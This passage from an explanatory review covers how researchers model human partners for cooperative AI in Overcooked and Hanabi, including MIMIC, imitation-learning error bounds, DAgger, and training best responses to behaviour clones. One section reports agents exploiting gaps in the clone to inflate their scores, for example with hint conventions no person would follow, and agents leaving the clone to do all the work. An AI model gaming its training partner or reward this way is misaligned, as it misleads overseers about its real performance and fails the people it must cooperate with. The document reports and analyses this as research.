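| Stacking, one box | 80%, 0.21 | 81%, 0.18 | 82%, 0.21 |
| Stacking, two boxes | 49%, 0.15 | 61%, 0.07 | 53%, 0.16 |

When set for entropy, MIMIC matches or beats the plain policy on both measures in every row, though the gains are often small. The settings with the highest success often reduce variety, and for a human model the extra success isn't worth that loss.

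The researchers also used the *Wasserstein distance* to compare the situations each policy reached with those in the recordings. If you picture two distributions as piles of earth, the distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other. In Aligning, it fell from 0.70 to about 0.05 with either version of MIMIC. In Stacking, it fell from 9.43 to 0.75 with the settings for success but rose to 13.69 with the settings for entropy. Each figure comes from only five runs, so these differences may be partly due to chance.

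The plain policy in this comparison is weaker than it could be. Jia and colleagues' version succeeded in 84% of Aligning runs with an entropy of 0.66, better on both measures than either version of MIMIC in the table. Trivedi and colleagues also added descriptions to a stronger diffusion policy, BESO. Success rose only from 85% to 88%, but entropy rose from 0.61 to 0.72, so the gain in variety is probably real.

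It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the words. When the researchers replaced the descriptions in the Aligning task with random lists of numbers, the policy did worse than MIMIC but better than with no descriptions. Sorting the recordings into eight clusters and using the cluster averages as m worked worst of these alternatives. Embedding the descriptions with CLIP worked better than using a model trained only on text. GPT-4o's descriptions gave the highest success rate, and those from the open model Qwen2.5-VL came close. Those from o4-mini, another OpenAI model, gave the most variety but a lower success rate.

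### Results in Overcooked

In Overcooked, MIMIC controlled one cook and a human proxy controlled the other, so no people took part. The table shows the average score over 100 games. In the last column, MIMIC also uses a description of the other cook's behaviour.

| Kitchen | Without descriptions | MIMIC | MIMIC, using the other cook's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 115.8 | 151.8 | 148.4 |
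| Cramped Room, from images | 73.6 | 108.8 | 103.6 |
| Coordination Ring | 113.0 | 121.0 | 128.6 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 215.8 | 227.6 | 227.0 |

The gain in Cramped Room is nearly two soups per game. For comparison, an agent that Carroll and colleagues trained with the proxy itself scored about 155 to 160 there. In Asymmetric Advantages, their agent scored only 125 to 130, far below even the plain policy in the table, but the two papers probably measured scores differently in that kitchen, so the comparison makes little sense there.

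If MIMIC helped mainly by making cooks keep to one direction, the gain should be largest in Coordination Ring, but it is smallest there. The descriptions may not even distinguish the two directions. At each of five updates in a Coordination Ring game, Trivedi and colleagues looked up the training description closest to the one MIMIC generated. Each time it was the same general remark about moving to avoid congestion, which would fit a cook going either way. Another possible reason for the higher scores is that a new description changes the cook's action probabilities even when nothing else has changed, so it may free a cook who is stuck.

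Higher scores don't make MIMIC a better model of people. In two of the three kitchens, the Wasserstein distance between its actions and the recorded ones was slightly larger than the plain policy's (0.25 against 0.24 in Cramped Room, and 0.09 against 0.08 in Coordination Ring). In Asymmetric Advantages it was smaller, at 0.10 against 0.14.

The human proxy is also a single clone of many people, so it averages their styles, which is the problem MIMIC is meant to solve. Playing well with the proxy is therefore weak evidence that an agent would play well with individuals who each have a consistent style. In these games, MIMIC was the finished agent. Trivedi and colleagues suggest that it could also serve as the human model for training another agent, the use that matters most here, but they didn't test this.

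### Steering behaviour with a description

A designer can also write the first description. On their project page, Trivedi and colleagues give Overcooked examples such as "Carefully navigate around the green-hatted agent to avoid collisions." If this works well, researchers could produce cautious or hurried partners without recording more people.

In a test of steering on the Aligning task, GPT-4o watched each run and rated from 1 to 5 how well it matched the description. When MIMIC kept the designer's description throughout, ratings for descriptions of recordings it had not trained on averaged 3.83 from the top camera and 4.40 from the camera on the robot's hand. With a new description every 50 steps, the averages were 4.23 and 4.30, and success rose from 67% to 73%.

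These ratings are hard to interpret because they came from a language model, GPT-4o, which also wrote the descriptions used in training. Knowing how GPT-4o rates runs paired with the wrong description would help, because many descriptions of pushing a box are so similar that a mismatched one might also get a 4.

The updates can also undo the designer's instruction. In one run, the designer wrote "I rotate the box first before aligning it with the target". At step 49, MIMIC replaced this text with a description whose closest match in the training set was about pushing the box directly without rotating it. A designer who wants a partner to stay cautious for a whole game may have to turn the updates off, but then the partner can't use them to recover from mistakes.

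### Other ways to get a chosen style

With the method of Petitbois and colleagues, a designer can instead control style by picking recordings with some property and using only their style lists, since each list belongs to a known recording. The researchers did this for recordings that lasted 70 to 80 steps, and the policy produced runs with a similar mix of lengths without further training. In Overcooked, a designer could use this to choose the slowest cooks. But this approach selects from recorded styles, while MIMIC can at least attempt a new one.

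In *Offline Reinforcement Learning of High-Quality Behaviors Under Robust Style Alignment* (2026), researchers write short programs that label the recordings by style, and a policy learns to match a chosen label while also doing the task well. *UBCL* (2025) argues that imitation gives designers too little control, so it uses reinforcement learning to produce chosen styles. *Policy Improvement with Style-Specific Demonstrations* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) starts from weak players with distinct styles and makes them more skilful without changing their styles. These aims suit computer-controlled game characters better than human models, which should keep people's mistakes and reproduce only styles that people have.

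With enough data, a human model can represent a particular person. Chess is the best-studied case, since many players have thousands of recorded games. The chess program Maia-2 predicts human moves from the position and the players' skill ratings, and *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) extends it to individuals by replacing the rating with a list of numbers learned for each player. According to *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026), this method can adapt to a new player from as few as 20 games, after learning from other players with about 2,500 games each.

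A human model also has to behave realistically with partners who don't appear in that person's recordings. Hanna (2026), in *Amadeus*, tested a similar ability in models of eight elite chess players. Each model learned its player's habits only from games against players outside the group. The models then played each other, and Hanna compared the results with 1,609 real games between the eight. One method reproduced the players' choice of openings well enough that the correct matching of models to names fitted the real games better than any of the other 40,319 possible matchings, but it did little to improve the predicted shares of wins, draws and losses. A second method improved those predictions more clearly but helped less with the openings. Models of individuals can therefore partly generalize to new opponents, but these players left far more data than any Overcooked player has.

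A model that learns style from recordings can also identify people by the situations they were in, without learning how they respond to them, as Kang and Narasimhan (2026) warn in *Implicit Neural Representations of Individual Behavior*. They fit one code to each episode without knowing who was acting, then test whether the code identifies the person. Of the methods they compared, theirs was best at recognizing Formula 1 drivers on a track it hadn't trained on, but its accuracy was still low, and some simpler methods did better on chess. The problem may be harder in a shared kitchen, because where a cook goes depends partly on the other cook, so a code that seems to describe one person's style could actually describe the partner's.

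### How much variety the recordings contain

All these methods need recordings in which people act differently in similar situations. Datres and colleagues found little of this variation in standard robot simulation benchmarks, where a plain clone trained on squared error did about as well as more complex policies. *Much Ado About Noising* (2025) likewise finds that diffusion policies don't perform better on such tasks because they capture several ways of acting. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) attributes the lack of variety in the learned policies to sparse data. Each situation appears only a few times in the recordings, so they rarely show two people making different choices in the same one.

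Overcooked helps with modeling individuals because its small grid has few positions, and people return to them often. But Trivedi and colleagues describe the existing recordings as short and similar in style. Carroll and colleagues trained each of their clones on about eight recordings, which covered at most 16 people. If only one of those people habitually waited for the other cook to move first, a clone could learn that habit from only one game with one partner.

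## How real partners differ from recorded ones

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the situations or partners an agent meets in training and those it meets in use. Training with a clone leads to four such shifts. First, the clone's small errors can take it into situations nobody recorded. Second, an agent that trains with the clone can learn to seek out those situations. Third, the people who later play with the agent may not resemble the people in the recordings, and fourth, they may change how they play because of what the agent does. More recordings of the same players would reduce the clone's errors but would do much less about the other three shifts.

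### How small errors add up

Suppose a clone picks a different action from the person it copies in 1% of timesteps, independently each time. The probability that it does so at least once in a 400-step game of Overcooked is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 98%, and in nearly two games out of three the first difference occurs within 100 steps. The clone may then be in a situation that nobody recorded, where its error rate can be far above 1%.

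Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classical bound on the damage. Let C(π) be the total cost of an episode of T steps under policy π, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step. If π* is the person's policy and the clone π has an error rate of ε in the situations the person reaches, then

C(π) ≤ C(π*) + T²ε

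One factor of T comes from the chances to make a first error, and the other from the steps that error can spoil. With T = 400 and ε = 0.01, the extra term is 1,600, four times the highest possible cost, so the bound is useless here.

In some tasks, a few mistakes do cause many more. Suppose a program has to alternate 0 and 1 by switching whatever it wrote last, and it slips 1% of the time. After a slip, every digit is wrong until another slip restores the correct order. By a formula that Ross and colleagues quote for sequence prediction, a run of 400 digits has on average four slips and about 175 wrong digits.

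Most slips in Overcooked do far less damage than one that leaves the clone stuck for good. A pair that delivers ten soups in a 400-step game scores 200 points and takes 40 steps per soup. If it makes four slips and each wastes three timesteps, it loses 12 steps, or about 6 points. But if the first slip left the clone stuck against a wall for the rest of the game, the pair would have about 97 useful steps on average and score less than 50. Mistakes in Hanabi are harder to recover from, because the team loses a life it can't get back when someone wrongly plays a card.

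Not every difference is a mistake. Two people who each go right 60% of the time and left 40% of the time will choose differently in 48% of cases. If both routes are equally good, these differences don't hurt performance.

### Asking people about the clone's situations

Ross and colleagues also prove a better bound, which depends on how easily a person could recover from an error. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the person takes over straight afterwards. If the clone has an error rate of ε in the situations *it* reaches, then

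C(π) ≤ C(π*) + uTε

If u stays the same as episodes get longer, doubling an episode's length doubles the extra cost instead of quadrupling it. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the episode, u is about as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again.

Ordinary recordings don't show what people would do in the situations the clone reaches. Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects this information:

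1. Train a clone on recordings of people.
2. Let the clone play, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask a person what they would do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the data and train a new clone on everything collected so far.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the clone that does best on validation data.

The person can also take some of the actions in the early rounds, because a poor first clone may otherwise waste the person's time on situations that a better clone would never reach. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the clones satisfies the linear bound, apart from a constant. The ε in this guarantee is the error rate of the best single policy on all the situations collected, so it can still be high if the network is too simple to imitate the person in those situations.

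DAgger is harder to use in a shared kitchen than in a single-player game. A person would have to look at a frozen picture of the kitchen and choose one of six actions, without having played up to that point. They might choose differently in a real game, where they would know what the other cook had just been doing.

### Why long episodes need not be so hard

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that the quadratic bound is often too pessimistic for clones trained with cross-entropy loss. The classical argument multiplies up from the error rate per step, whereas they directly bound the probability that the clone and the person ever act differently during an episode. If the person always does the same thing in the same situation, this bound is inversely proportional to the number of recorded episodes and need not depend on their length. This is roughly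 because a longer episode gives the clone more chances to make a mistake but also more examples to learn from.

Their bound on the lost return is

J(π*) − J(π) ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here J is the average return, R is the highest possible return, |Π| is the number of different policies the clone could have learned, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. If the player can earn up to 1 point per step, R equals the number of steps, and the loss grows linearly with it. If R is fixed, the loss doesn't grow with episode length. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the clones did not fall further behind in longer episodes.

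The result needs the clone to use the same network at every step, which the clones in Overcooked and Hanabi do. Two other conditions are harder to meet with people:

- **The person must be predictable.** For a person who sometimes acts at random, Foster and colleagues show that the number of episodes needed can still grow with the square of their length, even if the learner can query the person. The growth is slower when mistakes are easy to recover from.
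- **The network must be able to represent the person's policy.** *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) notes that errors can build up again, even in simple problems, when it can't. A clone without memory that averages many players can't represent a person who remembers which way they were walking.

Foster and colleagues also show that querying people has no general advantage over cloning when both use the same number of episodes. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) instead counts the individual decisions that a person has to label, and finds that querying needs fewer of them when mistakes are easy to recover from. This comparison seems more useful for human models, where a person's time is the main constraint.

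Imitation is harder for robots and cars because their actions are continuous quantities, such as a steering angle. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that errors can then grow exponentially with the number of steps. An error that grows by 5% per step is about 130 times larger after 100 steps. Exponential growth can occur even in a system that recovers from small disturbances on its own, if the clone is a smooth policy without randomness. In the proof, the recordings are consistent with two different systems, and any policy that imitates the recordings well makes one of those systems unstable. Committing to several actions at a time, using a diffusion policy, or recording a wide enough range of situations can avoid the problem.

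### How an agent exploits gaps in the clone

A clone can end up in unfamiliar situations by chance, but training an agent with it can also steer it there. Reinforcement learning searches for whatever earns the agent the highest return with that particular partner. In situations the recordings don't cover, the clone's behaviour depends on accidents of its training, and the agent learns to exploit the ones that raise its score.

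Suppose ten plans each lead to a different unrecorded situation, and each would earn 100 points with a real person. With the clone, each plan's score is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 20. The agent picks the plan that scores highest with the clone, which on average appears to earn about 131 points but still earns 100 with a person. The agent usually rejects an ordinary plan that earns 110 with both the clone and people, even though that plan would be better.

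In Hanabi, an agent might try a hint that no person would give at that point. If the clone happens to respond with the right card, the agent learns to use the hint as a command. Hu and colleagues warn that such strategies can confuse people, who may abandon their usual play or even quit. They suspect that their own agent overfitted in this way when it averaged 23.19 points with a clone that scores only 19.72 with itself.

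The rule that makes a stuck clone take a random action could create a similar gap in Overcooked. An agent could learn to block the clone's path until the clone randomly moves aside, while a person might wait for the agent to move.

More recordings of people playing with people may not help much, because they rarely contain the strange situations the agent creates. Carroll and colleagues suggest recording people with the current version of the agent from time to time and retraining the human model on the results. This is close to DAgger, except that people play the game instead of labelling pictures. Each new agent may expose new gaps in the human model, so one round is unlikely to be enough.

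### Players with other skills and conventions

A clone that accurately models the recorded players can still be a poor model of the people the agent meets. Hu and colleagues took their Hanabi data from BoardGameArena, but expert players tend to use other sites. The researchers recruited 56 testers with a wide range of experience, who played with an unfamiliar human expert and with an agent trained as a best response to the clone. The table leaves out two newcomers, who scored zero with both partners.

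| Tester's own description | Testers | Average with a human expert | Average with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 17 | 9.1 | 14.8 |
| Intermediate | 23 | 14.6 | 19.5 |
| Expert | 14 | 23.1 | 16.9 |

The agent scored higher than human experts did when paired with beginners and intermediate players, but about six points lower when paired with experts. The groups are small, so the agent's advantage with weaker players could partly be luck. The gap with experts is large compared with its standard error, so it is probably real. Hu and colleagues think that experts do well together because they follow a few well-known sets of conventions, and that the agent's training data contained few such players.

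Suppose 90% of the recorded players read a hint as "play this card" and the other 10% read it as "keep it". An agent that trains with a clone of these players will use the hint to mean "play", and partners like them will understand it nine times out of ten. Partners from a community where everyone reads the hint as "keep" will misunderstand it every time.

Tests on held-out recordings from the same population can't show whether an agent can work with people who play differently from everyone in the recordings. Carroll and colleagues' human proxy, for example, shows only whether an agent has overfitted to one clone.

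### When people respond to the agent

People also learn during a game. In Overcooked, they work out an agent's habits and get out of its way, while a clone without memory reacts the same way however often the agent has blocked it. The recordings show people adjusting to each other, but not to a partner that behaves like the agent.

Some people change their behaviour because they know their partner is a program. In many of Carroll and colleagues' games with real people, participants made little attempt to cook and mostly watched the agent or got in its way. The researchers guessed that these participants were trying to find out where the agent would fail. Before their main analysis, the researchers removed 41 games, some because the recording was broken.

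Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, explain why good imitation gives no protection when a partner departs from the recorded behaviour. They consider a program that recommends actions to a group, such as an app that suggests routes to drivers, and that learned from the recommendations of an expert. The *value gap* is the most that any driver loses under the new app compared with the expert if everyone follows the recommendations. The *regret* of an app σ is the most that any driver i can gain by ignoring it:

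Regret(σ) = max over i and φ of [Jᵢ(σ, φ) − Jᵢ(σ)]

Here φ is a way of deviating from the recommendations, Jᵢ(σ) is driver i's return if everyone follows them, and Jᵢ(σ, φ) is driver i's return if they alone deviate. The *regret gap* is the new app's regret minus the expert's.

Tang and colleagues prove that the value gap can be zero while the regret gap grows in proportion to the length of the episode. In their example, the group stays on one path as long as everyone obeys, and the new app copies the expert perfectly on that path. If one member deviates at the first step, the group ends up in a situation that even infinitely many recordings of obedient groups wouldn't include. The expert would have known what to recommend there, but the new app could recommend anything.

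Regret measures how much a team member gains by deviating. In Overcooked, both cooks share the same reward, so a partner has no selfish reason to deviate, but may still do so by mistake or habit. This can hurt the team if the recordings don't show how to respond. For example, if every recorded pair walked clockwise, an agent could copy them perfectly and yet stand still for the whole game when a new partner walks anticlockwise from the first step.

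Two approaches limit the regret gap. The first uses recordings that cover every situation, including those that follow a deviation. If each situation takes up at least a fraction β of the recorded time, cloning has a regret gap of order εuT/β, where u is now the largest loss that a single deviation can cause. If the rarest situation takes up 0.1% of the time, dividing by β multiplies the bound by 1,000. Tang and colleagues remove the 1/β factor with an algorithm, MALICE, that gives more weight to situations that deviations make common. The second approach, used by their algorithm BLADES, lets members deviate during training and asks the expert what to recommend next. Both algorithms are currently impractical because they have to check every possible deviation.

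Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Equilibria from Data*, prove a stronger negative result for two-player zero-sum games. In some of these games, no method that uses only recordings can learn a policy that is safe against deviations, even with unlimited data and full knowledge of how actions change the situation. Their algorithms avoid this limit by querying the expert, without the enormous amount of computation that the earlier ones need. To halve the remaining error, the faster algorithm needs about 16 times as many queries, and the more widely usable one needs about 256 times as many. Cloning needs only about four times as much data when the recordings cover the situations that matter, and *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) reports that this rate is the best possible without queries.

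### Learning to cooperate by watching others

These results assume that a deviating partner could do anything. People usually try to do well, which can make the problem easier. In *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate*, Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2025) ask how many recordings an agent needs if it can assume its partner is trying to do well.

In their model, two players repeat a simple game for T rounds. Each has N possible actions and a private *type*, which determines their payoffs. The agent learns from recordings of pairs from some population, which include the players' types, and then plays with a new member whose type it doesn't know. Loftin and colleagues make two assumptions about the population:

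- **Consistency:** whatever their partner does, members nearly always earn almost as much over the game as they would have with the best single action, chosen in hindsight.
- **Compatibility:** when two members play together, they nearly always do almost as well as in some efficient equilibrium. This is a pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing alone, and no other such pair is better for both.

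Consistency alone isn't enough, even with unlimited recordings, because the members may only ever reach poor outcomes together. With compatibility alone, members may punish a partner forever for a single wrong move, so the agent has to imitate them perfectly. For example, members may begin with a secret handshake of k moves each that reveals their types. With N actions to choose from, there are N²ᵏ possible handshakes, and the agent needs to have seen nearly all of them. Two actions and five moves each give 1,024 handshakes. An agent that has seen half of them still fails about 48% of the time, and it must see about 970 to fail less than 5% of the time.

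The handshake remains a problem when both assumptions hold, but the agent no longer has to imitate people for the whole game. In Loftin and colleagues' approach, the agent imitates members for the first T̃ rounds, then commits to a fixed strategy based on how those rounds went. A consistent partner will adjust to that strategy, and the agent chooses it so that the partner's best reply earns them about as much as before. This approach works only if real pairs already cooperate well within T̃ rounds.

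The error from imperfect imitation is at most

N^(2(T̃+1)) · |Θ| · T̃² · log(K) / K

where K is the number of recorded games and |Θ| is the number of types. Take two actions, two types and a game of 20 rounds. To bring this error down to 0.1, an agent that imitates for all 20 rounds needs about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ recordings. One that imitates for only five rounds needs about 36 million.

This is a large reduction, but 36 million recordings is still far too many for a game with two actions. The bound covers the worst case, where a player's action after one history gives no information about what they would do after a similar one. Real players are more regular than this, and a neural network can make use of that regularity. The assumption of consistency may be harder to defend, since a person who gives up on the agent, or blocks its path to see what happens, isn't trying to earn the best score.

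## Training an agent against a human model

A clone can be a useful training partner even if it is a mediocre player and a flawed copy of people, as long as it behaves more like a person than a copy of the agent would. To train an agent with a clone, researchers freeze the clone's network and use reinforcement learning to find a best response to it.

### The training loop

Once the clone stops changing, its moves become one more part of how the kitchen behaves. Let T(s′ | s, a, b) be the probability that situation s leads to s′ when the agent takes action a and its partner takes action b. With a clone h as the partner, this becomes

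T_h(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b h(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b)

The partner's action no longer appears on the left, so the agent faces an ordinary single-player problem. It looks for the policy π that maximizes

J(π, h) = E[Σₜ γᵗ rₜ]

where rₜ is the team's reward at timestep t. Carroll and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so during training a reward loses 1% of its value for each timestep of delay. They used PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far the policy can move in one update. The training loop works like this:

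1. Play 30 games of 400 timesteps in parallel, with the clone as the partner.
2. For each of the agent's 12,000 actions, estimate whether the team then earned more or less than the agent expected.
3. Make the better actions more likely and the worse ones less likely, without changing the clone.
4. Repeat with new games, for several million timesteps in total.

The agent can therefore play thousands of practice games with a partner built from about eight recordings of people. It also gets small extra rewards for putting an onion in a pot, picking up a dish while a soup is cooking, and taking out the soup. Without these rewards, it would have to deliver a whole soup by luck before it could learn anything. The extra rewards shrink to zero during training.

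Agents that trained with a competent clone from the start often never learned to cook and left the clone to earn the reward alone. This is probably because an untrained agent mostly gets in the way, so standing aside is the quickest way to raise the score. Carroll and colleagues therefore began with self-play and moved gradually to the clone. In Cramped Room, training was all self-play for the first 500,000 timesteps, and the share of self-play then fell linearly to zero by 3 million. In Asymmetric Advantages, the shift ran from 1 million to 7 million timesteps. Forced Coordination needed no self-play, because an agent there gets no reward if it stands aside.

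### Results with a simulated person

Carroll and colleagues paired several kinds of agent with the human proxy, the clone they had kept out of training:

- **Self-play** agents had trained with copies of themselves.
- **Population-based training** had three agents train with one another. The program regularly replaced the weakest with a copy of the strongest that had slightly different training settings.
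- **The clone** played as the agent itself.
- **The best response to the clone** had trained with the loop above.
- **The gold standard** was a best response to the proxy. It had trained with the partner it would meet in the test, so its score shows roughly what the recipe could achieve with a perfect human model.

Each pair played 100 games, and the researchers repeated the reinforcement learning with five random seeds. The self-play and population-trained agents did very well with their own training partners, but with the proxy they struggled to match even the clone. The best response to the clone scored higher than both and came closer to the gold standard. The clone's score usually fell between theirs and the best response's.

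The gold standard scored lower than self-play agents do with copies of themselves, because a slow or clumsy partner limits the score any teammate can reach. A better human model can't raise that limit, but it can close the gap between the best response and the gold standard, a gap caused by differences between the clone and the proxy.

Yan, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *An Efficient End-to-End Training Approach for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, prove a limit on this gap. Suppose that in every situation, the model and the real partner differ by at most ε in the probability they give to any group of actions. If α is the highest reward in one timestep, the best response to the model loses at most

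2γεα / (1 − γ)²

Halving the model's error halves the bound, but the bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 20 and an error of 1%, it allows a loss of 3,960, almost twice the highest possible return. The bound also requires the model to be accurate in situations that nobody recorded.

The proxy is an easy test for this method because, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge, the training clone is probably more like the proxy than like a real person.

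### Results with 60 people

They then recruited 60 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person played all five kitchens with only one type of agent: the self-play agent, the population-trained agent or the best response to the clone.

The type of agent had a significant effect on the score (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01). F compares the variation between the three types with the variation within each type. The best response scored significantly higher than the self-play agents (p = .01) and the population-trained agents (p < .01). It beat both in three kitchens and was about level with the better of them in the other two. Carroll and colleagues explain the differences between kitchens as follows:

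- **Cramped Room and Coordination Ring:** both the clone and the reinforcement learning worked well. The agent and a person together outscored the other agents' teams and also pairs of people.
- **Asymmetric Advantages:** the same was true when the agent played on one side of the kitchen. On the other side, the training worked poorly, and the agent left most of the hard work to the person.
- **Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit:** the clone was a very poor model of people, so the agent still expected the wrong behaviour and did less well.

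The evidence is weaker than these p-values suggest. The 224 in the test shows that the analysis treated games rather than people as separate observations, even though one person's five games are likely to resemble each other. The main analysis also excludes 41 uncooperative or broken games. With those games included, the advantage over self-play just misses significance (p = .06), and F(2,250) is 4.10. The paper reports p < .01 for this F value, but the correct p-value is about .018.

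The study didn't test the clone with people. Carroll and colleagues infer that the best response would have outscored the clone where it outscored pairs of people, since a clone usually can't beat the players it copies. But a clone that always takes its most likely action sometimes can, so the inference is uncertain.

They also used cross-entropy loss to measure how well each policy predicted what people did in these games. The self-play and population-trained policies predicted people badly, while the clone and the proxy did fairly well, even though neither was trained on games between people and AI agents. To avoid infinite losses, the researchers treated any probability below 0.001 as 0.001, which limits the loss on one decision to 6.9. This mostly helped the self-play and population-trained policies, because they were often confident and wrong. A self-play agent acts as if its partner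 will do what it would do, so these losses fit the idea that it scores low because it predicts people wrongly.

### What the agent learned to do

Carroll and colleagues watched the games and offered some tentative explanations for the scores. In Asymmetric Advantages, the best response learned to use both pots, depending on the situation, while self-play agents waited at the top one.

In Coordination Ring, the self-play agents usually acted as if everyone would go one particular way round for each part of the job. When a person came the other way, the agent and the person kept colliding until the person gave way. The best-response agent led when carrying a dish to a finished soup, taking the shorter path even if someone was standing there, but tended to follow when carrying onions, adapting to the route the person had chosen.

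Training against a human model helped less with real people than with the proxy, probably because people adapt. In Cramped Room, self-play agents carrying a soup always went right and then down, even when a person was blocking the corner. Unlike the proxy, people learned to keep clear, which helps the most rigid agents most. The best response can't learn to take advantage of this adaptation, because the clone it trained with never adapts.

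### Why the planner got stuck

Carroll and colleagues also tried replacing reinforcement learning with a planning program, which searches ahead for the best sequence of moves. Planning was practical in only two kitchens. A planner that knew exactly how the proxy would act did well, but one that relied on the clone's predictions often did much worse because it got stuck in loops.

In these tests, the clone and the proxy always took their most likely action. Suppose the planner's path goes through a square where the proxy is standing, and the clone predicts that the proxy will step aside. The planner walks forward, but the proxy stays where it is. The planner then searches again from the same situation, gets the same wrong prediction and walks forward again. Because the planner doesn't learn from the failed attempt, the loop can last for the rest of the game.

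An agent trained by reinforcement learning is less likely to have this problem, because its training partner sometimes takes less likely actions and the agent gets practice responding to them. The planner therefore fails partly because the clone's randomness was removed.

### Is the clone useful only because it is noisy?

This suggests another explanation for the whole result. A clone acts more randomly than a trained agent, so its partner encounters more situations. Perhaps this variety makes the best response more robust, regardless of whether the clone resembles people.

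Carroll and colleagues thought it unlikely that training with a human model helped only by exposing the agent to more varied situations. They argue that population-based training should also make agents more robust, but it didn't solve the problem. They also note that a planner can act sensibly from any situation, yet one that assumed an optimal partner still lost much of its score with the human proxy. The first argument is weak because the population had only three agents, which trained together and may have settled on the same habits. The second is better because it shows that an agent can handle every situation and still fail if it is wrong about its partner. The researchers accepted, though, that training in a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the loss, and suggested training one agent on arbitrary kitchens to find out.

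Later work suggests that variety explains a lot in Overcooked. Yan and colleagues trained agents by self-play but made the partner act at random part of the time:

π_partner = ε · π_random + (1 − ε) · π_agent

The full method, E3T, also predicts the partner's next action. With ε at 0.5 in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, where it was 0, E3T averaged 114 points with human proxies, compared with 66 for ordinary self-play, and its training used no human recordings. Random actions alone, without the predictions, beat self-play in four of the five kitchens when the partners were other AI agents. In a three-player football game, teams of players from separate self-play runs scored a goal in 7% of attempts on average, and adding random actions in training raised this to 49%. But in Coordination Ring, the score with the proxy was highest at ε = 0.5 and fell when the partner acted at random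 more often. In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), E3T outperformed every other method tested except the paper's own.

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, came close to running the experiment that Carroll and colleagues had suggested. They trained agents by self-play in a huge variety of generated kitchens, leaving out the five standard ones, and tested them with 80 people in two of those five, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. The agents outscored ordinary self-play agents that had trained in those two kitchens. They scored lower than E3T, but people rated them as better partners.

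Neither group compared its agents with a best response to a clone, so the noise explanation still lacks a direct test. A direct test would involve training one agent with a clone and another with a partner that is equally random and reaches as many situations but doesn't act like a person. Variety probably accounts for much of the clone's benefit in the standard kitchens, but it helps less in the kitchens of Gessler and colleagues where one cook has to signal the recipe. In the larger of two such kitchens, training from varied starting situations didn't improve cross-play (−16 points, compared with −12 for ordinary self-play).

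### Cyclone and other Hanabi agents

The noise explanation is less convincing in Hanabi, because random moves can't teach an agent what people mean by a hint. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (Kantack, 2021) describes a Hanabi agent called Cyclone that learned with a model of one person, Kantack himself.

Cyclone rates each legal move on 12 factors, such as the probability that the move plays a card that fits. It multiplies each factor by a weight, adds up the results and picks the move with the highest total. Suppose a safe discard has a weight of 0.1 and playing a card that fits has a weight of 1. If these were the only factors, a discard that is certainly safe would score 0.1 and playing a card with a 50% chance of fitting would score 0.5, so Cyclone would play the card.

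Kantack trained it in two stages. He first looked for weights that reproduced 376 of his own decisions, and the best set chose his move 64.2% of the time. He then kept this human model fixed and looked for the weights that scored highest when playing with it. In both stages, the program picked four weights and tried all 81 combinations of lowering, keeping or raising each one. It kept the best combination and repeated the process until the score stopped improving.

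The second stage changed the weights in ways that make sense for a human teammate. The weight for a safe discard rose from 0.1 to 0.55, perhaps because Cyclone is better than people at judging what to discard. Cyclone also became more cautious about hints, since people sometimes single out cards that don't fit. Its weight for playing a singled-out card was 1.5 after training with the human model, compared with 5 in a version trained by self-play. More randomness in training wouldn't necessarily teach an agent to allow for this specific mistake.

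Cyclone won a contest at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, in which 21 people who were new to the agents played two games with each of seven agents. It averaged 16.5 points, about 4 more than a version of the agent SAD trained by *off-belief learning*, a method that uses no human data and discourages private codes. The other five agents were Rainbow and Fireflower, which play well with copies of themselves, and three more from the laboratory.

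The contest doesn't show how much of that lead came from the human model. Kantack chose the 12 factors with advice from Hanabi players, and five of them describe human conventions, so even the self-play version started with knowledge that the other agents had to learn. He doesn't report how that version scored when playing with the 21 people.

Dizdarević and colleagues make a more controlled comparison, between agents that differ mainly in their training partners, though they use human proxies instead of people. The table shows the agents' average scores.

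| Training partner | Two-player game | Three-player game |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the agent | 10.2 | 6.3 |
| Clone of a small set of games | 19.4 | 11.9 |
| Clone of the full set of games | 22.6 | 18.8 |

The small two-player clone averaged only 2.1 points when it played with the proxies, yet training with it almost doubled the agent's score. The clone has probably learned roughly what hints mean but makes too many fatal mistakes to finish a game, and reinforcement learning can supply the missing skill. The last row is close to a gold standard, since the proxies also started as clones of the full data. With fewer recordings, scores are about 3 points lower for two players and 7 points lower for three.

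Agents can also learn compatible play without human data. An agent trained with off-belief learning scored 21.0 in the two-player game, higher than the best response to the small clone. The order was the opposite in Kantack's contest, but the agents and partners were different, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

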